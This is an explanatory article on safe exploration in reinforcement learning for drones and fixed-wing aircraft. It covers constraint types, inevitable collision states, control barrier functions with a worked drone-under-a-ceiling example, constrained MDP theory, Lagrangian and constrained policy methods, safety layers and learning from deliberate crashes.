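# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for drones and other unmanned aircraft: assumptions and trade-offs

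## What is safe exploration, and why is it hard on an aircraft?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. It tries commands, receives a score for what follows, and gradually comes to prefer the commands that scored well. On an aircraft, some of those trials can end in a crash. Safe exploration means keeping the vehicle within stated safety limits while the controller tries new actions and learns from them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) lists limits on altitude, speed, acceleration and orientation, along with the edges of permitted airspace and the distance to the ground and to other aircraft.

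### How reinforcement learning works

The state is what the controller needs to know about the vehicle at one moment. For a drone, that is mostly its position, velocity and attitude, or how it tilts and points. An action is a command, such as a total thrust and three turning rates. After each action the controller receives a reward, a single number calculated with a formula the designers choose. They might give a point for every metre of progress towards a target. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and is now usually a neural network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes the cycle that most algorithms share, in which the controller observes the state, applies an action, then observes the next state and the reward. The algorithm uses the growing record of these steps to improve the policy.

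Improvement means a higher return, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ lies between 0 and 1.

Because of the discount factor γ, the return by itself can put little weight on a crash that is still seconds away. With γ = 0.99 and fifty decisions a second, the penalty for a crash five seconds ahead shrinks to about 8% of its full size.

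A controller has to try actions to learn what they are worth, so it must divide its time between actions it already rates highly and actions that might turn out better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and most other texts call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off. The simplest rule, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action it rates highest. If ε is 0.1 and the drone makes fifty decisions a second, it executes about five random commands every second. Boltzmann exploration is gentler because it gives more promising actions a higher probability, but it too ranks actions by reward alone. García and Fernández warned in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that ε-greedy exploration can crash a helicopter constantly. They judged in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that most exploration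 methods ignore the risk of the actions they try.

### Learning with a model and without one

Model-based learning builds or uses a model of the vehicle's motion, predicts what each action would do, and chooses actions based on those predictions. Model-free learning improves the policy from observed outcomes alone. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a practical advantage of model-free learning, that the computer never has to store a full description of the system. The larger advantage is flexibility. If a delivery drone picks up a parcel of unknown weight, a model-free learner can adjust to the new behaviour without anyone writing down the new mass or how it changes the equations of motion. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe reinforcement learning in general as highly adaptable to new contexts, and say that it gives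 up formal guarantees in exchange.

Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, study learning controllers for aircraft and treat a crash as a "fatal state", which the vehicle must avoid whatever reward it might collect later. They consider model-free learning poorly suited to safe exploration because it works through reward, and fatal states have no reward attached in their formulation. Adding a large penalty for crashing helps the finished policy but does little for the first flights. As García and Fernández observe, an agent exploring at random without prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

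A controller with a model of the aircraft's motion can predict that an action would cause a crash and reject it before trying it. The prediction is never exact, and Mannucci and colleagues acknowledge that a model prevents fatal states only as well as it approximates the real motion. Their solution, when engineers can bound the error, is to predict a set of possible next states that contains the true one. The set grows as the controller predicts further ahead.

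### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

*Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017) produced a good controller through unsafe training. A small commercial drone flew in random directions through 20 indoor environments until it hit something, 11,500 times over 40 hours of flying. The learner was an image classifier, not strictly a reinforcement learner, and it sorted camera images into those taken far from a collision and those taken just before one. In one hallway, the finished controller flew 115 metres on average before a collision, compared with 25 metres for a controller that estimated depth from the camera image and 96 metres for human pilots who saw only that image. In a corridor with glass doors, it flew 28 metres and the humans 84. Each of the 11,500 training collisions was a failure of safe exploration, but the project could tolerate these crashes because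 a cheap, replaceable hull protected the rotors.

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a paper with "safe" in its title may address safety during learning, during deployment, or both. Engineers train most flight policies in simulation and then freeze them, so the policies don't change in service. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes this as the usual practice and notes that performance can drop sharply when real conditions differ from those in training. A policy that kept learning in flight could adapt to real conditions, but its exploration could endanger the aircraft.

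A test of safe exploration therefore has to count violations while the policy is still changing. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) reports this count for a simulated quadrotor that had to learn its own dynamics. The full method kept the vehicle inside its limits across the training episodes in 98 of 100 experiments, while the two alternatives did so in none. Whether that rate is good enough depends on the guarantee claimed for the method.

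### Three strengths of promise

Brunke and colleagues sort safety guarantees into three levels. Let c be a number that is zero or negative as long as the vehicle respects a limit. For a ceiling, c could be the vehicle's height minus the ceiling's height.

A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every time step. For a drone flying under a ceiling, this means never touching the ceiling.

A probabilistic constraint requires Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, so it permits a violation with a probability of at most 1 − p. In the formula that Brunke and colleagues give, p applies to each step separately. At 50 steps a second, a minute contains 3,000 steps. If violations were independent, a probability of 99.9% per step would leave only a 5% chance of a minute without any. Real violations tend to cluster, so the actual chance would be higher, but a designer who wants a safe flight has to set the probability for the whole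 flight.

The weakest level only encourages safety. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward, or keep the expected total of a safety cost within a budget, E[Σc] ≤ d, where c is now a cost. A reinforcement learning problem with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. If the cost is 1 for each flight that hits the ceiling and the budget is 0.05, a policy that hits the ceiling in one flight out of twenty satisfies the constraint. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, object that policies trained this way may do well in experiments and still fail catastrophically once deployed, because nothing in the method rules it out.

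A budget makes sense for battery drain or noise, where good flights can offset bad ones. Good flights can't offset a collision, which is why Molnar and colleagues call for strict constraint satisfaction on aircraft. However, Brunke and colleagues stress that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. A hard constraint relies on those assumptions at every step of every flight.

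### What flight changes

A quadrotor's four rotors all push along the same axis of its body, so it has to tilt to move sideways, which diverts some of the thrust that was holding it up. At a tilt of 45 degrees, only 71% of the thrust acts upwards, so holding height takes 41% more thrust than hovering does. If the motors cannot supply the extra thrust, the drone sinks as it moves sideways. Engineers call such a vehicle underactuated, meaning that it has fewer independent controls than directions of motion. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) lists underactuation, along with limits on motors and attitude, among the reasons why adaptive control of these machines is difficult. For a learner, a limit on position also restricts tilt and thrust, because these affect the drone's position after some delay.

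The problem is harder for a fixed-wing aircraft, because it stays up only by moving forward. It cannot pause while a computer works out its next move, and it has to roll before it can turn. In *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024) planned routes for a small aircraft with a minimum turn radius of 67 metres and a maximum climb angle of 8.6 degrees, which gains about 15 metres of height for every 100 metres over the ground. The aircraft cannot climb as fast as a steeper hillside rises, and turning away takes a circle about 130 metres across.

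There is also little time to correct a mistake in flight. *REFLEX* (2026) trains a quadrotor with a soft frame to recover from collisions, and 70% of its simulated training episodes began from states measured between 30 and 300 milliseconds after real impacts. In 300 milliseconds, a drone without thrust falls 44 centimetres and reaches almost 3 metres per second. A human supervisor with a finger on a button is too slow to intervene during much of that time.

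It is also unclear what a stop button should do on an aircraft. A factory arm or a car can stop and stay still, but a multirotor falls if its motors are turned off, and a fixed-wing aircraft that loses power has to make an unplanned landing. Staying safe in the air requires continued control, with working sensors and motors, and the right fallback depends on the vehicle. Lim and colleagues had their aircraft fall back to circling at constant height. Their planner needs to check only one lap for collisions, because every later lap follows the same path. They tested the planner, which involved no learning, in a real flight through a steep valley in the Swiss Alps.

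### When failure is already certain

A learner controlling a vehicle with momentum cannot stay safe just by refusing any action that breaks a limit at the next step. Actions that seem to violate nothing now can still steer a system to a point where it can no longer avoid disaster, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

Roboticists call that point an inevitable collision state, a term Fraichard and Asama introduced in *Inevitable collision states*. From such a state, a collision eventually occurs whatever the vehicle does next. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle driving at 100 kilometres per hour towards a large wall two metres away. It has not yet hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The region of such states around an obstacle grows with the square of the speed, because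 the stopping distance does. The region can also have a strange shape. For a small aeroplane near a cave of narrow, winding passages, it may include every state inside the cave, as well as the states outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid flying in.

Mannucci and colleagues extend the idea to all kinds of failure and call these states "lead-to-fatal". They note that a sensor can warn of a nearby wall, but no sensor can detect that a state is lead-to-fatal. That has to be worked out from the vehicle's speed, the force it can produce and everything in its path, and in general this can't be done exactly. LaValle writes that planning software does not compute the region at all, because it is too complicated.

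The safe set contains all the states that the limits allow. A state is recoverable if some available control can keep the vehicle in the safe set from then on. The doomed vehicle in front of the wall is in the safe set but is not recoverable. A set of states is control-invariant if, from any state in it, some available control can keep the vehicle inside it from then on. If such a set lies within the safe set, all of its states are recoverable, and a controller that keeps the vehicle inside it avoids the doomed region without needing that region's exact boundary. Designers can therefore use a control-invariant set that is smaller than the full set of recoverable states, provided they can verify it.

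### A drone under a ceiling

Suppose a drone is flying in a room with a ceiling 3 metres high. It is at 2.5 metres and rising at 3 metres per second. Ordinary propellers push in one direction only, so as long as the drone stays level, the most it can do to end the climb is to cut its thrust and let gravity slow it. (Quadrotors with reversible thrust, like those in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), could also push downwards and would stop sooner.)

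A body that rises at speed v and slows at a constant rate a climbs a further v²/(2a) before it stops. With a equal to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, a drone rising at 3 metres per second needs 9/19.62 = 0.46 metres to stop. It has 0.5 metres, so the state is recoverable, with 4 centimetres to spare. At 3.2 metres per second the drone would need 0.52 metres and would hit the ceiling, even though it is still half a metre below it and has broken no limit. At 3 metres per second the drone covers the spare 4 centimetres in 14 milliseconds, so if its controller makes fifty decisions a second, one every 20 milliseconds, braking one decision late would make it hit the ceiling.

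Subtracting the braking distance from the room that is left gives a single number for all this:

h = z_max − z − v²/(2a)

Here z is the height, z_max is the ceiling, and v is the climb speed, which counts as zero when the drone descends. If h is zero or more, the drone can still stop in time. If h is negative, it cannot. To see how a command changes h, write u for the vertical acceleration, which can go no lower than −a. During a climb,

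dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u = −v(1 + u/a)

Under full braking, u = −a, so the bracket is zero and h stays constant. A drone that starts with h ≥ 0 can therefore keep h ≥ 0 until it stops climbing, and then hover. The states with h ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set. A function that is non-negative on such a set, as h is here, is called a barrier function, and a computer can use it to test whether an action keeps the vehicle inside the set.

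The test itself has a history. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set of this kind exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary, that is, when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. A controller that relied on this alone could ignore the boundary until it got there. The modern version, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out, applies a condition everywhere in the set:

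dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The constant α is a positive number that the designer picks. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that passes through zero.) Far from the ceiling h is large, and the condition lets it fall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks too, and at h = 0 only Nagumo's condition remains. For the climbing drone the inequality rearranges into a cap on the acceleration, u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). With α = 2 per second it gives these values:

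| Height (m) | Climb speed (m/s) | Room left (m) | Braking distance (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 1.54 | +0.27 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | −6.27 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 | −9.54 |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | −0.02 | −9.94, not available |

At one metre the drone may still speed up a little. At two metres it must brake at about two-thirds of full strength, and at 2.5 metres it has almost no choice of command. In the last row the condition requires more braking than gravity can supply. Molnar and colleagues point out that a designer who calculates the safe command as though the motors had no limits, and clips it afterwards, loses the formal guarantee.

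The simpler function z_max − z, the distance to the ceiling, fails here. It equals 0.5 in both of the last two rows, but only one of them is recoverable. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the thrust, so the test cannot separate good commands from bad ones. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a geometric limit does not by itself ensure that some control exists to prevent a later violation. A standard repair is to cap the climb speed at a fixed multiple of the distance left. In this room the multiple can be at most about 1.8 per second, or the drone would sometimes have to slow down faster than gravity allows. Half a metre below the ceiling, the cap then permits 0.9 metres per second, while the braking formula permits 3.1. Both rules keep the drone off the ceiling, but the cap gives a learner much less room to explore.

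All of this required knowledge that a model-free learner does not have on its first flight. Somebody had to measure the height of the ceiling and know that cutting the thrust slows the climb at 9.81 metres per second squared. That figure assumes that the motors respond at once and the air is still, since an upward gust weakens the braking. A margin of 4 centimetres is also useless unless the drone can measure its height to within a few centimetres and its speed to within a few centimetres per second.

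Given that knowledge, engineers can add a safety filter to a policy that has no protection of its own. The filter sits between the policy and the vehicle and checks each command, for instance against the inequality above, before it reaches the motors. It lets safe commands through and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one, usually the closest to the original.

A fallback controller, which Kim and colleagues and many others call a backup policy, is one that engineers trust to return the vehicle to safety and keep it there. Under the ceiling, it would cut thrust until the climb ends and then hover. For a fixed-wing aircraft, it could fly to a circular path clear of the terrain and stay on it.

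## Can a model-free learner explore safely with no prior knowledge?

A model-free learner with no prior knowledge cannot explore safely, whatever algorithm it uses. Without outside knowledge, such as the ceiling height and braking rate in the earlier example, it cannot tell a harmless command from a fatal one until it has tried them.

### Two commands that look alike

Suppose someone releases a drone in mid-air. It will fall unless it acts, and it has two commands, A and B, that it has never tried. One makes it hover and the other flips it over. Its sensor readings and records give no evidence of which is which.

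The drone could be one that command A would crash or one that command B would crash. The learner's records are the same in both cases, and its rule for choosing can depend only on those records, so it picks A with the same probability p on either drone. The first drone therefore crashes with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so whatever rule the learner uses, at least one of the two drones has a crash probability of 50% or more. With ten untried commands of which only one is safe, the same reasoning gives a crash probability of at least 90% for at least one of the possible drones.

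A larger neural network would not help, because it would work from the same records. To choose between A and B, the learner needs information from outside its own trials. An engineer might know that A is safe, or have a log of what B did to a similar drone. Or the engineer might know that small commands have small effects, so the learner can try a little of A and stop if the drone starts to roll.

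*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how a novice pilot learns to fly a model helicopter. The pilot spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, puts it back down, and repeats this a little higher each time, staying low enough that switching off would still end in a safe landing. Even this novice starts out knowing that a short drop does no damage and that slightly more power gives slightly more lift.

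Theorists accept that a model-free learner cannot explore safely with no prior knowledge. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, call it a "mission impossible" to respect constraints throughout learning with no other information. The theorems in this field therefore assume that the learner has some prior knowledge, but the knowledge they assume varies.

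### A safe action that teaches nothing

Giving the learner a set of actions known to be safe may not be enough, as *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) shows. In the paper's setting, the learner picks one action per round, incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and gets a noisy reading of an unknown function f. An action a is safe if f(a) ≤ 0.

Suppose f is linear, so that f(a) is an unknown vector multiplied by a, and the only action known to be safe is a = 0. Because f(0) is zero whatever the vector is, the learner can repeat this action any number of times without finding out anything about f. A drone that may only sit on the ground with its rotors off is in this position.

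Sridharan and Yoo turn the example into a general result. Take a set P of safe actions with two properties:

- Even perfect knowledge of f on every action in P would not prove that any action outside P is safe.
- The best action in P costs at least c* more than the best action that is in fact safe.

A learner that guarantees safety on every round can then never leave P, so it loses at least c* per round, however long it practices. Its regret, meaning its total loss compared with always playing the best safe action, is at least T·c* after T rounds.

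The learner can do much better if the safe actions are informative. If f is linear and every action up to some size b is safe from the start, small actions in each direction reveal the slope of f, and therefore which larger actions are safe. The regret then grows roughly as (n/b)√T, where n is the number of dimensions of the action, so halving b doubles the bound. The learner therefore needs both initial safe actions and some known regularity that relates the actions it has tried to those it has not. These results cover separate decisions, with no momentum carried from one to the next, and Sridharan and Yoo leave reinforcement learning to future work.

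### Learning within a budget

Reinforcement learning has its own theory of safe exploration, built on the constrained Markov decision process and its cost budget d. The theory divides learning into K episodes, or K flights for a drone. The regret is the total reward lost compared with flying the best policy within the budget every time. If regret grows as √K, the average loss per flight shrinks as 1/√K, so a hundred times as many flights cut the average loss to a tenth.

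Earlier algorithms achieved regret of order √K, but their total constraint violation could also grow as √K. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked whether a learner could keep the same regret with less violation. The answer depends on what the learner knows about a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost c₀ is below the budget.

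If the learner has such a policy in hand, it can keep every episode's policy within the budget, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, and still have regret of order √K. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It flies the known policy and counts what each action leads to in each state.
2. From these counts it estimates rewards, costs and transitions, each with a margin of error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits.
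3. It keeps to the known policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost has dropped below the midpoint between c₀ and d.
4. After that, it considers only policies whose cost is within the budget even on the pessimistic estimate, and flies the one that looks best on an optimistic estimate of reward.

Optimistic reward estimates lead the learner to explore, and pessimistic cost estimates keep it within the budget. The regret bound has d − c₀, the gap between the budget and the known policy's expected cost, in its denominator, so starting from a policy that only just meets the budget makes the bound large.

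If a strictly safe policy exists but the learner is given only that policy's cost, Liu and colleagues bound the total violation by a constant that does not grow with K. The constant can be enormous. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a gap of 1, its main term is about 200 million, leaving out a logarithm and some fixed factors. Each episode can have a cost of at most 10, so the bound allows about twenty million bad episodes. Actual behaviour should be far better than this worst case, but the bound does not guarantee safety on an aircraft's early flights.

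A learner with "zero violation" may still crash as often as the budget allows, because the constraint applies only to a policy's expected cost. If the designer set the budget to zero, the theorem would no longer apply, because it requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and costs cannot be negative.

The theory also scales poorly to flight. It assumes a finite number of states, and its regret bound grows with that number to the power of 1.5. A quadrotor's motion takes about twelve numbers to describe. Dividing each into ten levels gives 10¹² states, which contributes a factor of 10¹⁸ to the bound. The algorithm with a known safe policy is also model-based, because it estimates how the system moves, so even a learner that builds a model as it goes needs outside information to begin safely.

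Huang and colleagues report a more encouraging result in a setting that separates exploration from the task. The learner first gathers data under a safety constraint and only afterwards receives a reward to maximise. Given a safe baseline policy, their algorithms need as many trials as the best unconstrained ones, up to constant factors. This suggests that safe exploration need not be slow and that the main difficulty is obtaining the baseline. They argue that many engineered systems already have a controller that has proved safe in use, even if it performs poorly.

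### Being able to get home

A budget limits how often things go wrong on average. Moldovan and Abbeel instead define safety as the ability to return. Most exploration algorithms with guarantees assume that a system can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake, but a helicopter can't recover from a crash.

In their definition, an exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy that would bring the vehicle home with a probability of at least δ, whenever someone decided to end the experiment:

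E[Pr(reach home | explore until recalled, then follow the return policy)] ≥ δ

The outer average runs over all the flight dynamics to which the learner still assigns some probability. Requiring that the aircraft be able to return is different from requiring a recoverable state. An aircraft that has flown into a valley too steep to climb out of might circle there safely until its fuel runs out, but it could not return.

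A single return policy must work for all those possible dynamics. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely versions of the world, where the way back from a certain state leads through a different neighbouring state in each. A way back exists in both versions, but its route is uncertain, so entering that state is unsafe. They also show that a list of forbidden states would not work, because the same state and action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one.

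Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is provably NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case without computing time growing very rapidly with the size of the problem. To get around this, the algorithm replaces the uncertain dynamics with the average dynamics and subtracts a correction for how uncertain each action is. It first finds the best return policy under this corrected model, then picks the most informative exploration policy whose corrected chance of return is still at least δ.

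The correction is strict. Suppose an action either certainly leads home or certainly strands the vehicle, with even odds as to which. The true chance of return is 50%. The average dynamics also give 50%, but the correction subtracts 50 percentage points, so the algorithm treats the chance of return as zero. Any policy that passes the test is safe by the definition, but the test also rejects some safe policies. This loss of safe exploration is called conservatism, and accepting it here makes the problem solvable by a computer.

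Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares, and one of their problems was exploring Martian terrain. The learner started with a prior belief about the dynamics that let it use observations from one place to learn about places it had not visited. They consider this ability to generalize critical for safety, since without it the learner would face the two lookalike commands again.

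### Penalties and their price

Methods built for tables and grids don't scale to a neural network that flies a drone from continuous measurements. Most methods that do scale change only what the model-free learner maximises. The simplest subtracts a penalty w from the reward for each unit of cost.

The difficulty is choosing w. Imagine that a fast delivery flight earns 10 points and crashes 5% of the time, while a slow one earns 6 points and crashes 1% of the time. The drone can also stay on the ground, for no points and no crashes. The average scores are then:

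| Penalty per crash | Fast flight | Slow flight | Staying grounded | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 | Fast |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Fast and slow tie |
| 200 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Slow |
| 700 | −25 | −1 | 0 | Grounded |

A designer who wants at most 3% of flights to crash cannot work out the right penalty from that limit alone, because the penalty also depends on the crash rates, which the learner is supposed to discover.

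Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically. They call it a multiplier, λ, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the "price" of violating a constraint. The learner maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and after each batch of flights it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here J_c is the average cost of the current policy, d is the budget and η is a step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

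In the delivery example, suppose that the budget is 3%, λ starts at 0 and η is 1,000. Suppose also that the learner flies 200 times between updates and always finds the best policy for the current λ. It begins with fast flights, which are two percentage points over budget, so each update adds 20 to λ. After five updates λ reaches 100, where slow flights become equally attractive. By then the drone has flown 1,000 times and crashed about 50 times, and those crashes raised λ.

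The penalty weight λ does not settle neatly either. When λ is just above 100, the learner flies slowly every time, which is under budget, so λ falls. Once λ is just below 100, the learner goes back to flying fast. The best policy within the budget is an even mixture of the two, but the learner swings between them.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* why this matters for safety. The older guarantees for Lagrangian methods add up the violations over all episodes, so episodes under budget cancel out episodes over budget. A learner that alternates between 5% and 1% against a budget of 3% has a total violation of zero, although it is over budget half the time. They point out that being overly careful in the next episode does not make up for a collision.

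Müller and colleagues therefore count only the episodes that go over budget. Their algorithm adds a term that rewards some randomness in the policy and another that pulls the multiplier towards zero, which together damp the swings. They prove that the total violation, counted in this stricter way, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. It was the first method of this efficient kind with such a proof, and in small simulated problems the undamped versions did not show this slower growth. Under the guarantee, violations become rarer or smaller on average as learning goes on, but they can still happen at the beginning, and it too applies only to finite tables of states.

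### Constrained policy optimization

Lagrangian methods meet the cost budget eventually. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method intended to keep every policy along the way within the budget, even when the policies are large neural networks. At each update, the method searches for a better policy among those that choose actions with probabilities similar to the current policy's. It uses data from flights with the current policy to estimate how the expected cost would change, and it rejects any candidate whose estimated cost exceeds the budget.

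The estimate is reliable only near the current policy, so Achiam and colleagues worked out how wrong it can be. The true expected cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ now limits the size of the update, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose a single action. Take δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and suppose that ε is only 0.001. The second term is then about 1.4. If a crash costs 1 and a flight can crash only once, the expected cost can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound excludes nothing.

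Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably stays within the budget, but its steps would be too small to be practical, so they use the looser one. They report that the looser update enforced the constraints in simulated robot locomotion. Even the strict version needs a first policy that already meets the budget, which an untrained network is not guaranteed to do. The budget is again an average over flights, which is why Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, considered the method unsuitable for systems that have to be safe in every state they visit.

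### Why the crash usually comes first

Penalties, multipliers and constrained updates all depend on recorded costs to identify danger. If the cost is 1 for hitting the ceiling and 0 otherwise, every recorded cost is zero before the first collision. Until then, the penalty is zero, the Lagrange multiplier does not rise, and a constrained update estimates zero cost for every policy change. The learner therefore treats a command that leads to the ceiling like any other.

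A model-free learner rarely learns to avoid a collision after just one. Dalal and colleagues note that it has to violate the constraints "enough times" for the bad outcome to affect its estimates for earlier states. Momentum slows this further. Even if the drone that was half a metre below the ceiling and rising at 3.2 metres per second brakes fully, it hits the ceiling about a quarter of a second later, after 13 decisions at fifty per second. Those 13 commands were the best available, and the mistake came before them. The learner needs other flights, in which the drone braked earlier and survived, before it can tell which command caused the collision.

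Designers can reduce the problem by penalizing near misses, for instance with a penalty that rises as the drone approaches the ceiling. The learner then gets a warning before it hits anything. But someone has to know where the ceiling is and how close is too close, so the learner no longer starts without prior knowledge.

### Correcting one step ahead

Dalal and colleagues wanted no violations at all during learning, and they added a small piece of prediction to get there. Their safety layer is a safety filter that learns its prediction from data. It relies on a safety signal c, such as the drone's height, which must stay below a limit C. A neural network g learns how strongly each part of the action moves the signal over one time step:

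c(next) ≈ c(now) + g·a

If the predicted value is over the limit, the layer makes the smallest change that brings it back. It calculates

m = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g))

and replaces the action a with a − m·g. Take a drone at 2.9 metres under a 3-metre limit that accepts a climb speed as its command and decides ten times a second, so that g is 0.1. The policy asks for 1.5 metres per second, which would take the drone to 3.05 metres. Then m is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the layer lowers the command by 0.5 to 1 metre per second, which takes the drone exactly to the limit. The correction needs a few lines of code and almost no computing time. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at any moment. Dalal and colleagues found this reasonable even near corners, and suggest merging limits that often apply together.

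Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in simulations in which an object had to stay inside a bounded region. With the layer, a standard learning algorithm never violated a constraint during training, and it learned faster than without it. However, this training began only after the network g had been trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending early if the object broke a limit. They expect that in a real system the data would come from existing logs, with a cautious controller taking over whenever operation became unsafe. The learner would then get its outside information from the logs, and another controller would have kept the system safe while they were recorded.

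The layer also predicts only one step ahead, which suits a drone that follows speed commands immediately. A drone controlled by thrust has momentum. At fifty decisions a second and 3.2 metres per second, it climbs 6.4 centimetres per step, so even a layer with perfect one-step predictions would not intervene until the drone was within about that distance of the ceiling, and the drone needs 52 centimetres to stop. The linear formula also wrongly predicts no change for a command of zero, although a climbing drone keeps climbing.

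Dalal and colleagues openly assume that adjusting one action, or a few, is enough to prevent a violation, and they set each limit slightly inside the true boundary to allow for inertia. A fast drone would need a much larger margin. At 5 metres per second the braking distance is 1.27 metres, and a fixed margin of that size would close off over a third of a 3-metre room, even to a drone that is barely moving.

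### A comparison on a cart and pole

In 2021, Brunke and colleagues compared three versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular model-free algorithm: the standard version, one with a penalty for coming close to a violation, and one with the safety layer. They used a simulated cart-pole, a cart that slides along a track and balances a pole, with limits on the cart's position. Each version collected over nine hours of simulated experience, and the comparison covered ten random seeds.

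The penalty and the safety layer led to the same final performance, with substantially fewer violations during training than standard PPO. The safety layer kept the system within its limits better than the penalty did and learning was no slower, but it needed careful tuning, especially of the margin that determines how early it reacts. Brunke and colleagues did not present the results as proof that any approach is superior. Their software also included a simulated quadrotor, but they used the quadrotor to test a controller with a learned model, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how the three versions would perform in flight.

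The test and its choice of methods are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since evaluated constrained methods on quadrotors, and part of the field has moved on to learning a model during exploration, as in *ActSafe* (2024). *ActSafe* keeps a set of policies that are safe even under pessimistic assumptions about the model's errors, then runs the one expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. Its safety guarantee requires the true dynamics to meet a mathematical smoothness condition, which lets the learner judge actions it has not tried. On larger simulated tasks, including some with camera images as input, it had significantly fewer violations than the comparison methods, though not zero.

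### Accepting the crashes

If a model-free learner has to fail to learn what failure is, one answer is to let it fail on cheap hardware. Gandhi and colleagues did this in 2017, using a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby model, to collect the 11,500 collisions described earlier. The drone hit something every 12.5 seconds on average. After its accelerometer registered an impact, it used its camera to return to the starting point and set off again, until a collision left it unable to continue.

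The drone learned to predict from a camera image whether flying straight ahead was a good idea. To steer, it made this prediction for the left part of the image, the whole image and the right part, and turned towards the side with the better result. Gandhi and colleagues wanted collisions in the data because recordings of good human flying contain no examples of what to avoid. The collision data seems to have helped the drone avoid glass doors and bare walls, where the controller that estimated depth made mistakes.

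In tests in six indoor environments, with five flights in each, the drone flew further before a collision than the depth-based controller in all six. It also flew further than the human pilots in the hallway, both without chairs in the way and with them, averaging 87 metres to the pilots' 69 when there were chairs. The humans did better in the other four environments. In a hall with right-angled turns, they averaged 71 metres and the drone 22. Thousands of crashes taught the drone a useful skill but came nowhere near guaranteeing that it would avoid collisions, and the method depends on a vehicle light enough to hit walls without harming anyone.

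Later work extracts more information from each collision. *Collision Replay* (2021) predicts how many steps remain before an impact, whereas Gandhi and colleagues only sorted images into near and far. It scored 0.66 at recognising collisions less than eight steps away, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for a version trained only on near-or-far labels. Researchers also study crash recordings themselves, and *FPV-CRASH* (2026) is a dataset for finding, after a flight, the moment of impact in video from the drone's own camera.

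## What do the methods assume about the flight dynamics?

To learn without thousands of crashes, an algorithm has to predict what a command will do before trying it. The prediction depends on assumptions about the flight dynamics, or how the aircraft's state and the command determine its motion. The table lists the common assumptions, starting with the one that requires the most prior knowledge.

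| Assumption | What engineers must know | What breaks it in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Every force on the aircraft, in every state | Any gust, worn propeller or error in the weight |
| Approximate model with a disturbance bound | A rough model and the largest error it can make | A gust stronger than the bound |
| Motion linear in the command | That in any given state, equal changes in the command have equal effects | Slow motors, or a policy that commands rotor speed, since thrust grows with its square |
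| Smooth unknown part | How sharply the unknown forces can vary from one state to the next | Sudden changes in force, as at the edge of a jet of air |
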